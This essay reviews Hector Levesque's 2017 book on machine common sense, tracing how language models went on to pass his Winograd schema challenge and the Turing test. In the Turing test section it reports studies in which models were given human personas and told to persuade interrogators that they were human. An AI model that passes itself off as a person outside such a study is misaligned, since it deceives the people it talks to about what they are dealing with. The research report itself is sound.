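# Hector Levesque's "Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI" (2017) and how its forecast has fared

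## The book, the Winograd schema test and what Levesque forecast

*Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017) is a short book for general readers by Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. It is about giving machines common sense, the ability to use ordinary background knowledge to act sensibly in everyday situations, including unfamiliar ones. Levesque held that artificial intelligence researchers had largely dropped this problem around 1990 in favour of easier ones. In his view, learning patterns from large amounts of data, the method behind most of the field's recent successes, would not by itself give machines common sense. He also thought that the Turing test, the best-known measure of machine intelligence, rewarded the wrong skill, and he recommended replacing it with his own test, the Winograd schema. Language models passed that test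 within three years. How much this counts against him depends on his forecast, which was narrower and more hedged than some reviewers reported.

Levesque describes his field as knowledge representation and reasoning, the study of how to write down what an agent knows so that a computer can draw conclusions from it. He worked on formal accounts of belief, goals, intentions and ability, and on ways to keep automated reasoning from becoming hopelessly slow. Henry Kautz, in *Machines Like Us* (2023), a review of Levesque's later book, ranks him and his frequent co-author Ronald Brachman as pre-eminent in that tradition. Levesque therefore had a stake in the argument, and Sheldon Richmond, in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2021), a review named after the book, asks whether he was trying to "revive a dead horse" after investing a whole career in it. The suspicion is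 reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the forecasts were right.

Those forecasts come from several works. Levesque wrote the first paper on the Winograd schema in 2011 and expanded it with two colleagues in 2012. In 2013 he gave the lecture *On Our Best Behaviour* to fellow researchers when he received the Research Excellence Award of IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. The 2017 book presents the same concerns to a lay audience in ten brief chapters with almost no mathematics. *Machines Like Us* (2022), which he wrote with Brachman, goes further into how one might build a machine with common sense. Language models improved enormously between the 2013 lecture and the 2022 book, so the date of each claim matters.

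### The Turing test and two ways of building AI

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to avoid what he saw as a pointless argument over whether machines can think. An interrogator converses by typed text, and the machine passes if she cannot tell it from a person. Levesque accepted Turing's emphasis on behaviour but objected to the format, because a machine has to pretend to be a person to win.

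GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI", represents knowledge as symbols and reasons over them with explicit rules. The programme goes back to John McCarthy's 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. Richard Marshall's *Back To The Real AI*, the fullest review of the book, quotes McCarthy's criterion that a program with common sense works out, unaided, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it hears and already knows. Levesque builds on a version of this idea from the philosopher Brian Smith, the knowledge representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an intelligent system has a large store of symbolic statements that it treats as true, called a knowledge base. It applies rules of some kind of logic to derive new statements. Some of these concern what to do next, and through them the stored knowledge drives behaviour.

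Levesque acknowledged that this was not close to working. By Marshall's account, he named two very large gaps: nobody knew what kinds of symbolic structure the system would need, or what kind of processing would turn beliefs into sensible action. Classical logic is a poor fit for much of everyday thought. For example, a person who cannot see a lemon still assumes that it is yellow, which is a sensible guess rather than a deduction.

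Adaptive machine learning (AML) is Levesque's name for the rival approach, in which a system learns behaviour by extracting patterns from massive amounts of data. One of his examples is recognising handwritten digits, and the publisher's description of the book gives the driverless car as another. Levesque thought the field had changed the question more than it had improved on the old answer, and in a passage that Richmond quotes he called the move away from GOFAI "more like a shift in subject matter". He did not want AML to stop. *Real and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a blog review, reports that he gave it a place in what he called the Big Puzzle, the many separate problems that make up the study of the mind.

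A language model is a neural network (a large web of simple computing units with adjustable connections) trained to predict text, which can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes facts into it as statements; it acquires its knowledge from text during training. It is therefore a clear case of AML in Levesque's sense, although discussion of AML in 2017 focused mostly on image recognition, driving and medical diagnosis. This makes the record of language models fair evidence about his forecast.

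### The Winograd schema

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change reverses what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The standard example, from Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern's 2012 paper *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Asked which is too big, any adult says the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The name honours Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published an example in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

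Levesque and colleagues set four conditions:

- The sentence mentions two parties of the same sort: two men, two women, two objects or two groups.
- A pronoun refers to one of them but would suit the other equally well grammatically.
- The question asks which one the pronoun refers to.
- The sentence contains a "special word", and swapping it for an "alternate word" leaves the sentence perfectly sensible but flips the answer.

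The last condition matters most because it prevents a rule that ignores the special word from doing better than chance. For example, a programmer might notice that English pronouns more often refer to the subject of a sentence, and write a program that always picks the first party mentioned. The program would get the "big" version right and the "small" version wrong. Any rule that ignores the special word must give the same answer to both versions, so it scores exactly half over a set of complete pairs. The test uses one version of each pair, picked at random, so the rule's expected score is still half.

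A cleverer program might choose whichever party appears more often near the special word in ordinary text. The authors anticipated this too, and so disallowed an example in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. Both vehicles can go fast, but the word "fast" appears near racecars far more often than near school buses, so a program could choose correctly from word associations without working out which vehicle overtook the other. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They also rejected a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without using the rest of the sentence.

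They summed up this requirement as "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over large collections of text should reliably find the answers. The word "obvious" limits the requirement, because they could screen out the shortcuts they thought of in 2012 but not those that a much larger learning system might find for itself.

A schema can also fail by being too hard. In "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" might be either man, and a person would hesitate. The authors wanted questions that an untrained reader ("your Aunt Edna, say") answers at once, often without noticing any ambiguity. They estimated that 50 such questions would take a person about 25 minutes, and they set the pass mark at near-human accuracy, presumably close to 100%. Grading needs no expert judge because every question has two possible answers, one of them plainly right.

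In the 2013 lecture Levesque gave a scoring rule that punishes guessing. With N questions and a penalty k for each wrong answer,

score = max(0, N − k × wrong) / N.

He suggested N = 25 and k = 5. A machine with two errors then scores (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6, and one with five errors scores zero, despite getting 80% of the questions right. Someone guessing by coin toss would score above zero about once in 2,200 attempts. Later researchers mostly reported plain accuracy, by which the machine with two errors would score 92% rather than 0.6.

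Levesque and colleagues wrote that a machine that passed the test would very probably be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They had considered the stronger claim that anything answering correctly is thinking in the full sense we reserve for people, but backed away from it. However, they also wrote that doing better than guessing requires working out what is going on in the sentence, which is a claim about how the machine reaches its answer as well as about the answer itself.

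When the book appeared, the test still looked hard for programs to pass. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, describes a single contest, held in July 2016 with four entrants. The first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns drawn from literary texts. The best entrant got 58% right, and the contest never reached the second round.

### What Levesque forecast

Levesque attached no date or probability to anything in the book, which makes it easy to overstate his claims. Brian Clegg's enthusiastic review, *Common Sense, The Turing Test and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), says the book explains why AML "can never deliver true AI". The book's own phrasing is milder in the chapter on rare events, from which Nautilus (2017) printed an extract under the book's title. Levesque writes there that if all your expertise comes from sampling, "you may never get to see events that are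 rare" but important. This claim is hedged and covers only learners that rely entirely on samples. It is easier to check, at least in part, than a forecast that AML can never produce real AI, which no amount of waiting could confirm.

In the earliest forecast, from 2012, Levesque and colleagues called the knowledge-based approach, GOFAI in the book's terms, "the most likely path to success" on Winograd schemas. They believed that a system would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life to pass. They doubted that the statistical methods of the day could handle the reasoning required, but if such methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". The prediction about which approach would succeed is easy to check by looking at what kind of system passed. The claim that passing requires commonsense knowledge is much harder to check, because a network that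 answers correctly may have that knowledge or may have found some way to do without it.

In the 2013 lecture Levesque doubted that anyone could put a small program "on the web" and have it "acquire what it needs all by itself". A learner that started with little built-in knowledge and picked up broad, usable knowledge from text would be evidence against this. Whether a language model counts as "small" is debatable, since the program that trains it can be short while the resulting network is vast. He also expected the field's methods to produce savants, systems that excel at one thing and are useless outside their specialty. This forecast is easier to test, because a single system that did respectable work across many unrelated tasks, without separate training for each, would clearly count against it.

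The central claim of the 2017 book is about how people handle the unexpected. Levesque argued that when people cope with rare events, such as a sudden white-out on a snowy road, "a completely new mechanism appears to be at work", in a passage Marshall quotes. This mechanism draws on background knowledge rather than on routine skills polished by practice. The claim is about people, and it becomes a forecast about machines only if a machine would need such a mechanism too. Levesque plainly thought it would. Richmond quotes him calling the design of knowledge-based systems "really the only game in town". The forecast is hard to assess because behaviour alone doesn't reveal a mechanism. The nearest practical check is whether systems built by AML reliably handle situations unlike their training data, and whether they do so by drawing on general knowledge.

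Marshall reports that Levesque was quite confident people would one day build a computer with common sense, able to deal with routine and unexpected situations alike. He thought it remained so far off mainly for lack of demand, because the big research projects wanted systems that were very good at particular jobs. *Real and Artificial Intelligence* also reports that he doubted anyone would find general AI worth paying for. This forecast is about money and motives, so one can check it without settling what common sense is. He also dismissed the idea that superintelligence might arise by accident, which he compared to "inadvertently putting a man on the moon". He did worry about autonomy, and his advice on it could be good even if all his forecasts failed. If the future of AI lay in systems that manage normal conditions but fail in strange ones, he wrote, people should take care not to give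 them the independence that only an agent with common sense deserves.

By 2022 language models had passed his test, and Levesque's language had become firmer. TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022) quotes a passage from *Machines Like Us* in which he and Brachman say that predicting the future from what has already happened "won't cut it, no matter how brutish the brute force". Kautz quotes another, in which they ask what alternative there is to symbolic knowledge as a basis for common sense in machines and answer "so far, none." Brachman told TechTalks, however, that their proposal was a hypothesis that might later be disproved. Neither passage is in the 2017 book, and both commit Levesque to more than it did.

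## Levesque's case against imitation and against learning from data alone

Levesque's forecasts rest on a definition of intelligent behaviour. As *Real and Artificial Intelligence* reports it, people behave intelligently when they make good use of their knowledge in pursuing their goals. A test should therefore check whether a machine uses knowledge. Levesque also argued that a machine cannot get all the knowledge it needs from practice on examples, so researchers should give it a knowledge base and a way to reason over it. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and his defence of behaviour as evidence supports the case for language models more than it supports his own.

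### What imitation rewards

In the 2013 lecture Levesque asked what a program in a Turing test should do when the interrogator types "How tall are you?" An honest answer would reveal that it is a machine, so the program has to dodge the question or invent a false identity and lie about it convincingly. Neither skill has much to do with using knowledge to reach a goal. The publisher's description of the book quotes his moral that "we had better understand the difference between making it and faking it".

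Imitating a person can be very easy. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagined a speaker who only repeats "I love the Yankees!" and whom nobody could tell from a fanatical baseball fan. ELIZA, a program from 1966, used very simple methods to fool people into thinking they were talking to a psychiatrist. Levesque thought researchers could learn something about fooling people, but little about intelligence, from the programs that did well in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test.

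A defender of Turing can reply that all of these conversations were restricted in some way. A machine that kept up a false life story through hours of hostile questioning would have to know a lot about human lives. Levesque largely accepted this in 2009, when he took the relevant standard to be an unrestricted conversation of whatever length was necessary. The deception objection therefore doesn't show that a stupid machine could pass a long, open-ended test. But the test does give builders a reason to work on evasion, and a machine that understood everything and admitted to being a computer would fail. These two flaws seem reason enough to want a different test.

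### The Chinese Room and the book that adds

Winograd schemas still test a machine by its answers, so Levesque needed a reply to people who think that behaviour proves nothing about understanding. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts how Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His replies convince the people outside that a Chinese speaker is in the room, but he understands no Chinese.

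Many computer scientists answer that the whole system, Searle plus his instructions, understands Chinese even if Searle does not. Searle replied by imagining that he had memorised the instructions. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Levesque objected that Searle's argument depends on what is in the book of instructions. A large bilingual manual, for example, would teach Searle Chinese. Searle needs a book that someone could memorise and follow without learning the language, and Levesque argued there is no such book. Nobody knows what a complete book for Chinese would look like, so Levesque made the argument with a simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers.

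Suppose first that the book is a giant table. The reader finds the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on down twenty levels, then copies out the sum printed there, which is clearly not adding. But the list contains 200 digits, each with ten possible values, so the table needs 10^200 entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100 (the usual estimate is nearer 10^80), so by his figure each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. Marshall misprints the number of entries as "10×200", which is only 2,000, and calls it twice the number of atoms. A partial table would not help either, because one with 10^20 entries, roughly the most anyone could build in 2009, would have a 10^-180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

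Now suppose the book is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of any two digits, and three procedures. The first uses the table to add one digit to a three-digit number. The second repeats the first to total a column of twenty digits plus any amount carried over. The third applies the second to each of the ten columns from right to left, writing down the final digit of each total and carrying the rest. This book could exist, and anyone who memorised it would know how to add, even if they had never heard of addition.

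Levesque also considered an in-between case, in which the person works through the list by repeatedly using a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. He decided that this is still addition, but in base ten billion instead of base ten. The person takes the problem apart, looks up the pieces and combines them, and the method extends easily to longer lists. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would answer in one step and the person would not know how to add. Whether the person knows how to add therefore depends on whether the range of the task is too great for memory alone.

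Conversation has a far greater range than this. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a lookup table for the Turing test grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a speaker had only ten sensible choices for each word, a 200-word conversation could go 10^200 ways, as many as the entries in Levesque's table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the arithmetic in Searle's book, but it assumes that an interrogator may ask about numbers of any size, which would make the table infinite. Levesque's version assumes less, since twenty numbers that fit on one page are enough.

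This argument creates a difficulty for his later views. A language model is far smaller than a table of 10^200 entries, so if it can hold a long, unrestricted conversation, it cannot be looking up stored replies. By Levesque's reasoning, it probably has some of the abilities it appears to have. The argument depends on the program's size and the range of its behaviour, not on whether a person wrote it or a learning process produced it.

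However, the step from addition to conversation is weaker than Levesque made it sound. Any compact procedure that gets every sum right is addition under some description, because addition has an exact specification. Conversation has none, so a compact program might handle ordinary remarks well and strange ones badly. Random lists of numbers would expose a program that could do only some sums at once, but people do not talk at random, so a program with gaps in its conversation could go undetected for a long time. Levesque used a very simple program in the book to illustrate how hard it is to work out a process from its output. Limiting the program's size helps by ruling out the table, but several possibilities remain.

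Searle can also reply that his question was about meaning, and that someone who has memorised the pamphlet may not know that the marks stand for numbers, as Levesque admitted. This objection is serious if the question is whether a machine understands in the full sense, but it matters less for common sense, which is an ability to act sensibly. Levesque's own position is less clear. According to the publisher's description, the 2017 book argues that a program could pass the Turing test and be a "mindless zombie". That is hard to reconcile with the 2009 paper unless the test is short or lets the program pass by evading questions.

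### What background knowledge does

In the 2013 lecture Levesque took a Winograd schema and replaced its special word with a meaningless one: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of XYZZY." Was it the ball or the table that was made of XYZZY? There is no way to tell. He then supplied four facts:

- XYZZY is a trademarked product of Dow Chemical.
- It is usually white, but there are green and blue varieties.
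- It is 98% air, which makes it light and buoyant.
- A Swedish inventor discovered it.

Only the fact about air settles the answer. A ball made of something so flimsy would not go through a table, so the table must have been made of it. XYZZY is styrofoam, and people who read the sentence with "styrofoam" in place of "XYZZY" answer immediately because they already know roughly what styrofoam is like.

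This is a thought experiment, but a good one, because the sentence stays the same and only the reader's knowledge changes. Levesque calls such behaviour "cognitively penetrable", a term he took from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. It means that a person's beliefs affect what the person does, which is not true of a reflex. The example does not settle what form the knowledge takes. A system that changed its answer on learning about the air, and ignored the trademark and the colours, would pass the same check whether it stored its knowledge as sentences or as the strengths of connections in a network.

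Much of this knowledge comes from language. In Marshall's account of the book, people learn that lemons are yellow by seeing lemons, but most learn that bears hibernate by reading or hearing about it. They learn to ride a bicycle by practice, but they learn to look after a canary from a manual because trial and error could harm the bird. Levesque called the two kinds of learning street smarts and book smarts, and he thought AI research had neglected book smarts.

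### The long tail

Levesque's main argument against relying on AML concerns long-tailed distributions, in which events that are each very rare still matter a great deal in total. The extract in Nautilus gives the example of someone trying to estimate the average of a trillion numbers, nearly all of them small, by drawing some at random. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. Their average is 100, although eight of them are 3 or less.

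Larger numbers turn up as the sampling goes on, and each kind raises the average:

| Kind of number | How often it occurs | What it adds to the average | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the first ten | Nearly always | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | Once in 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 10 billion | Once in 1 million draws | 10,000 | 11,100 |
| 100 trillion | Once in 1 billion draws | 100,000 | 111,100 |

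Levesque rounds the last three averages to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The average keeps climbing because each kind of large number is a thousand times rarer than the last but ten thousand times bigger. The rarest kind accounts for about 90% of the true average, yet someone who draws a billion numbers has a 37% chance of never seeing one. That person would have every reason to trust an estimate that was too low by a factor of ten.

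He then asks the reader to treat each number as the deaths in one simulated year under a new technology. Without it, 36,000 people die each year, the number of traffic deaths in the United States in 2012. After a billion runs, the technology seems to kill about 10,000 people a year, so it looks well worth having. The next run produces 100 trillion deaths, which raises the average to about 100,000 and makes the technology look much worse than going without it.

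Levesque acknowledged that no technology could kill 100 trillion people and asked readers to overlook this, but the reversal depends on that impossible figure. If no year can bring more than eight billion deaths, the average comes to about 9,100 and the technology still looks better on expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance each year of wiping out humanity would be a good reason to refuse it anyway. His point about sampling is sound, but a single kind of rare event dominates an average only when the damage grows faster than the rarity, and in many practical settings the damage is limited.

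The driver in a white-out illustrates a more common problem. As Marshall retells it, snow hides everything the driver could see, and carrying on with the usual routine would be disastrous. The driver has to slow down and think, and perhaps remember a news story about someone in the same situation. An enormous variety of odd events can happen on the road, each of them rare, so however much they practice, human drivers and driverless cars regularly meet one that their practice didn't cover.

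This argument assumes a learner whose expertise comes entirely from sampling cases. That fits a system trained only on recordings of ordinary driving, but it fits a learner from text much less well, because text contains rules and warnings as well as cases. Someone who reads that a thousand of the trillion numbers are around 100 trillion can work out the average without drawing any of them, and Levesque gives his readers this information before the sampling starts. News reports also over-represent rare events, because reporters seldom write about uneventful drives. Levesque had already described learning from text as a way around the long tail when he praised book smarts, and even his driver in the white-out relies partly on what other people reported.

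He could answer that a machine trained on text is still sampling, only from sentences instead of events, and that it may learn how people write about white-outs without learning what to do in one. He and Brachman kept to the older description in *Machines Like Us*, in the passage against brute-force prediction that TechTalks quotes. But this reply changes the argument. The numbers show that a learner cannot get rare events from ordinary cases, but they have no bearing on whether it can get usable knowledge from reading. Levesque's doubts about learning from reading rest on a separate claim, that reading requires prior knowledge.

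### The proposed mechanism and its two hurdles

Levesque's alternative was the knowledge representation hypothesis, in which a system derives new statements from a symbolic knowledge base and acts on some of them. Marshall traces the idea to Leibniz, who noticed that people do arithmetic by manipulating written symbols and thought reasoning about ideas might work the same way. An outsider must be able to read the system's symbols as things it believes, and the symbols must affect what it does.

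This approach could help with rare events because a system could combine facts that had never come up together. Kautz describes an example from *Machines Like Us* in which an agent is driving to a store and stops at a red light that has not changed after five minutes. If the light is broken, the agent can turn round and cross at the next intersection. If it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade, and the agent needs to drive around the parade or go to a different store. An agent that knew about parades could work this out even if it had never encountered one at a red light.

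Kautz thought the proposed reasoning methods were inadequate for this. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, so the agent needs a general way to pick the likeliest, which means reasoning with probabilities. Earlier researchers had tried using default rules instead, such as "assume that the light is broken unless something suggests otherwise". Without probabilities, they needed another rule to break each tie between competing explanations under each combination of conditions, and the number of rules became astronomical. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are about a million combinations.

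This is a strong objection to the particular methods in the 2022 book, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Kautz himself considers Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one thing depends on others, a perfectly good way to represent knowledge. Levesque also saw a role for probability. In *Interview with Professor Hector Levesque, University of Toronto* (Furbach, 2019), he said that one could see many components of commonsense reasoning in logic and probability, at a coarse level. But the probabilities have to come from somewhere, and estimating them by counting past cases brings back the long-tail problem for rare events.

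Levesque named two more basic hurdles in the 2013 lecture. People get much of their knowledge through language, but need a great deal of knowledge to understand language. A machine that could read could fill its own knowledge base, and a machine with a full knowledge base might be able to read, but it is unclear how to get either started. He evidently still regarded this as unsolved in 2019. When Furbach asked which question he would like to see answered, he chose how people understand ordinary English so well in real time, including what its pronouns refer to.

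The other hurdle is the amount of computation required. Even a child's knowledge involves causes, exceptions, uncertainty and other people's beliefs, and symbolic reasoning about all of these seems to take far too many steps. A reasoner that checked every combination of 300 yes-or-no statements would face about 10^90 cases, the same sort of explosion that Levesque had used to argue against the lookup table. Better methods avoid much of this, and he spent part of his career on them, but common sense has to work within a second or two on a very large store of beliefs.

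These admissions give some support to the complaint that he was trying to revive a failed approach, as does Brachman and Levesque's *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021). By 2019, Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge by hand, had gathered millions of facts and rules and more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Brachman and Levesque conceded that this line of work had produced no robust system with general common sense. They argued that researchers had concentrated on collecting facts and neglected how an agent with goals would use them, especially when something unexpected interrupts a routine. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a supporter can blame any failure on the part that nobody has built yet.

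A long record of failure is still weak evidence that an approach is hopeless. Neural networks also spent decades on the margins, and Kautz dates their breakthrough to 2012, when one won an image recognition contest. Levesque's positive case for GOFAI has a different weakness because it argues largely by elimination. Marshall reports that supporters compare the hypothesis to natural selection, on the grounds that people plainly act on what they know and symbol processing is the only plausible explanation anyone has offered. Such an argument depends on there being no other plausible explanation, and it would lose most of its force if a system without a symbolic knowledge base began to show common sense.

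## The case that language models proved Levesque wrong

Levesque argued for a symbolic knowledge base on the assumption that no other route to common sense was plausible. In 2016 no route looked promising. The best of the six systems in that year's Winograd schema contest got only 58% of the 60 pronouns right. Guessing would have got somewhat under half, because some problems offered more than two possible answers. The winner was a neural network, while most of the others used knowledge-based methods and did no better than chance. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) trace what happened next in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

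The organisers had hoped for much higher scores. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz required entrants to score at least 90% to reach the second round, and planned to test every question on at least three adults first to make sure it was easy. Commonsense Reasoning, the group behind the contest, also offered small prizes for scores above 65%, but nobody scored that high.

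This was a poor trial of GOFAI, because the knowledge-based entrants had mostly supplied only the facts needed for examples already in print. Kocijan and colleagues describe a better trial from 2019, in which a reasoning program by Arpit Sharma solved 84% of a slightly larger set of schemas when a person translated the sentences into symbols and supplied the background knowledge. When software did the translating, the same program solved fewer than half. The weak point was reading the sentences rather than reasoning about them, and Levesque had named reading as a hurdle in 2013.

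### From chance to human scores

Researchers mostly measured progress with WSC273, a standard set of 273 hand-written Winograd schema sentences. Ernest Davis, one of Levesque's co-authors, wrote most of them, at about three schemas an hour.

A language model needs no special machinery to answer one. It assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

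P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

To test a language model on the trophy example, a researcher replaces "it" with each candidate, so that one sentence ends "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big". The model's answer is the candidate in the sentence it gives the higher probability. A common refinement compares only the probabilities of the words after the candidate, so that "suitcase" is not rejected merely because it is a rarer word than "trophy".

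Trinh and Le tried this in 2018 with models they built for the purpose and got 63.7%. Larger models scored higher, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, also raised scores. In the table, BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models are general language models. UNICORN is another, which its makers fine-tuned on several sets of commonsense questions. WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 crowd-written problems modelled on Winograd schemas.

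| System | Date | Fine-tuned? | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le | 2018 | No | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% | – |
| BERT | May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa | November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| People | – | – | 92.1% | 94% |

WinoGrande was meant to be a harder test that machines could not pass without common sense. But training on its problems raised RoBERTa's score on the original Winograd Schema Challenge to 90.1%, and models passed WinoGrande itself after about two years.

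Levesque and colleagues had said the knowledge-based approach was the most likely to succeed on these sentences, and that forecast was wrong. The first rule-based system to beat chance on all of WSC273 did so in 2018, scoring 57.1%. GPT-3's score is stronger evidence against Levesque than RoBERTa's, though it looks less impressive.

Nobody had fine-tuned GPT-3 on pronoun problems, so extra training on thousands of similar questions cannot explain its result. But some of the test sentences might have been in its original training text.

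Levesque's penalty for wrong answers lowers the machines' scores. RoBERTa's 90.1% means 27 errors in 273, and at five points an error its score is (273 − 135)/273, or about 0.51. But people don't score near 1 either. The 92.1% human accuracy in the table comes from a study that used 143 of the sentences, and it converts to about 0.6. Another study found only 86.5% human accuracy on WSC273, though its method is unknown. Levesque overestimated people when he presumed they would score close to 100%. The pass mark was near-human accuracy, and a machine had roughly reached it by November 2019.

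The leading developers have since stopped reporting WSC273 in their announcements. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, compiled 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models, and neither WSC273 nor WinoGrande is among them. Developers tend to drop a test once their models do well on it. WinoGrande scores still appear elsewhere. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report from October, gives scores of about 61% to 71% for small open models without fine-tuning, while *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives 91.4% for Jev, almost exactly what UNICORN scored five years earlier. These figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because their makers have moved on to harder tests.

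### Passing the Turing test

Language models also passed the test that Levesque wanted to replace. In Jones and Bergen's (2026) *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, interrogators exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to pick the person. The 284 participants, some undergraduates and the rest paid online volunteers, played 1,023 games. A program that nobody could tell from a person would be picked as the person in half its games.

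Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama won 38%. In a later round of 15-minute games with the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% and Llama won 56%.

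These results support Levesque's low opinion of the test. The persona changed how GPT-4.5 talked without making it more intelligent, yet it doubled the win rate. ELIZA, the program from 1966, won 23% of its games, while GPT-4o without a persona won 21% despite being vastly more capable. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they were usually right, so a model has to hide much of its knowledge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", which is very close to Levesque's complaint.

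The same results support his critics' view of machines. Jones and Bergen point out that a program cannot win with slang alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. The persona describes a character but doesn't script its replies, so the model must improvise answers to whatever the interrogator types and stay consistent for fifteen minutes. Levesque himself argued, with his example of adding numbers, that no table of stored replies could cover such a wide range.

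One could still object that the researchers helped the model by writing its persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions, then ran the test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail, since it had presumably learned from far less Finnish than English. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right. The sample is small, though, and the 33 decided judgements are still compatible with a true accuracy of two thirds. Games lasted at least half an hour, but judges asked only about five questions each.

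### One system, many tasks

Levesque expected the field's methods to produce savants, and that forecast has fared worse than his view of the Turing test. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model also writes software and converses on almost any subject.

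Language models' performance on real work is uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Those scores would be disappointing from a colleague, but a savant in Levesque's sense would be useless at such work.

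A defender of Levesque could reply that each model is a bundle of specialties, because developers train it heavily on mathematics and programming. That is partly true, but a single network has all these specialties and also does acceptable work on requests that nobody prepared it for. GPT-3 already showed some of this breadth in 2020, without separate training for each task. Levesque's doubt that a program could pick up what it needs from the web "all by itself" holds up a little better. People choose the training text and correct the model's behaviour afterwards, although most of the model's knowledge still comes from that text.

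### What Levesque's collaborators conceded

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and four colleagues write that it was "a mistake to assume" that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The challenge's designers had inferred that machines must use such knowledge because people do. The five think that language models resolve the pronouns very well, but that there is little evidence the models reason with common sense consistently. Two of the five, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had written the 2012 paper with Levesque, but he did not co-write this one.

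If the 2012 paper was right that beating the test takes commonsense knowledge, AML has supplied a good deal of it. If Levesque's collaborators are right, his replacement for the Turing test has the flaw he found in the original, since a machine can pass without the ability the test was meant to detect. Both possibilities count against him, but only the first refutes his main claim about learning from data.

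In February 2011, long before any machine did well on the schemas, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever ways to solve them without solving understanding. His warning is a reason to doubt that the collaborators simply changed their standard after machines met it. Later evidence also suggests that the schemas test something narrow. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models, mainly from the Llama family, with older systems built to work out what pronouns refer to. The older systems do worse on Winograd schemas but better on certain pronouns from real text.

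Still, a model could use knowledge even if its method differs from people's. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at what happens inside it.

### How models reach their answers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified copy of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then changed some features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the trace predicted.

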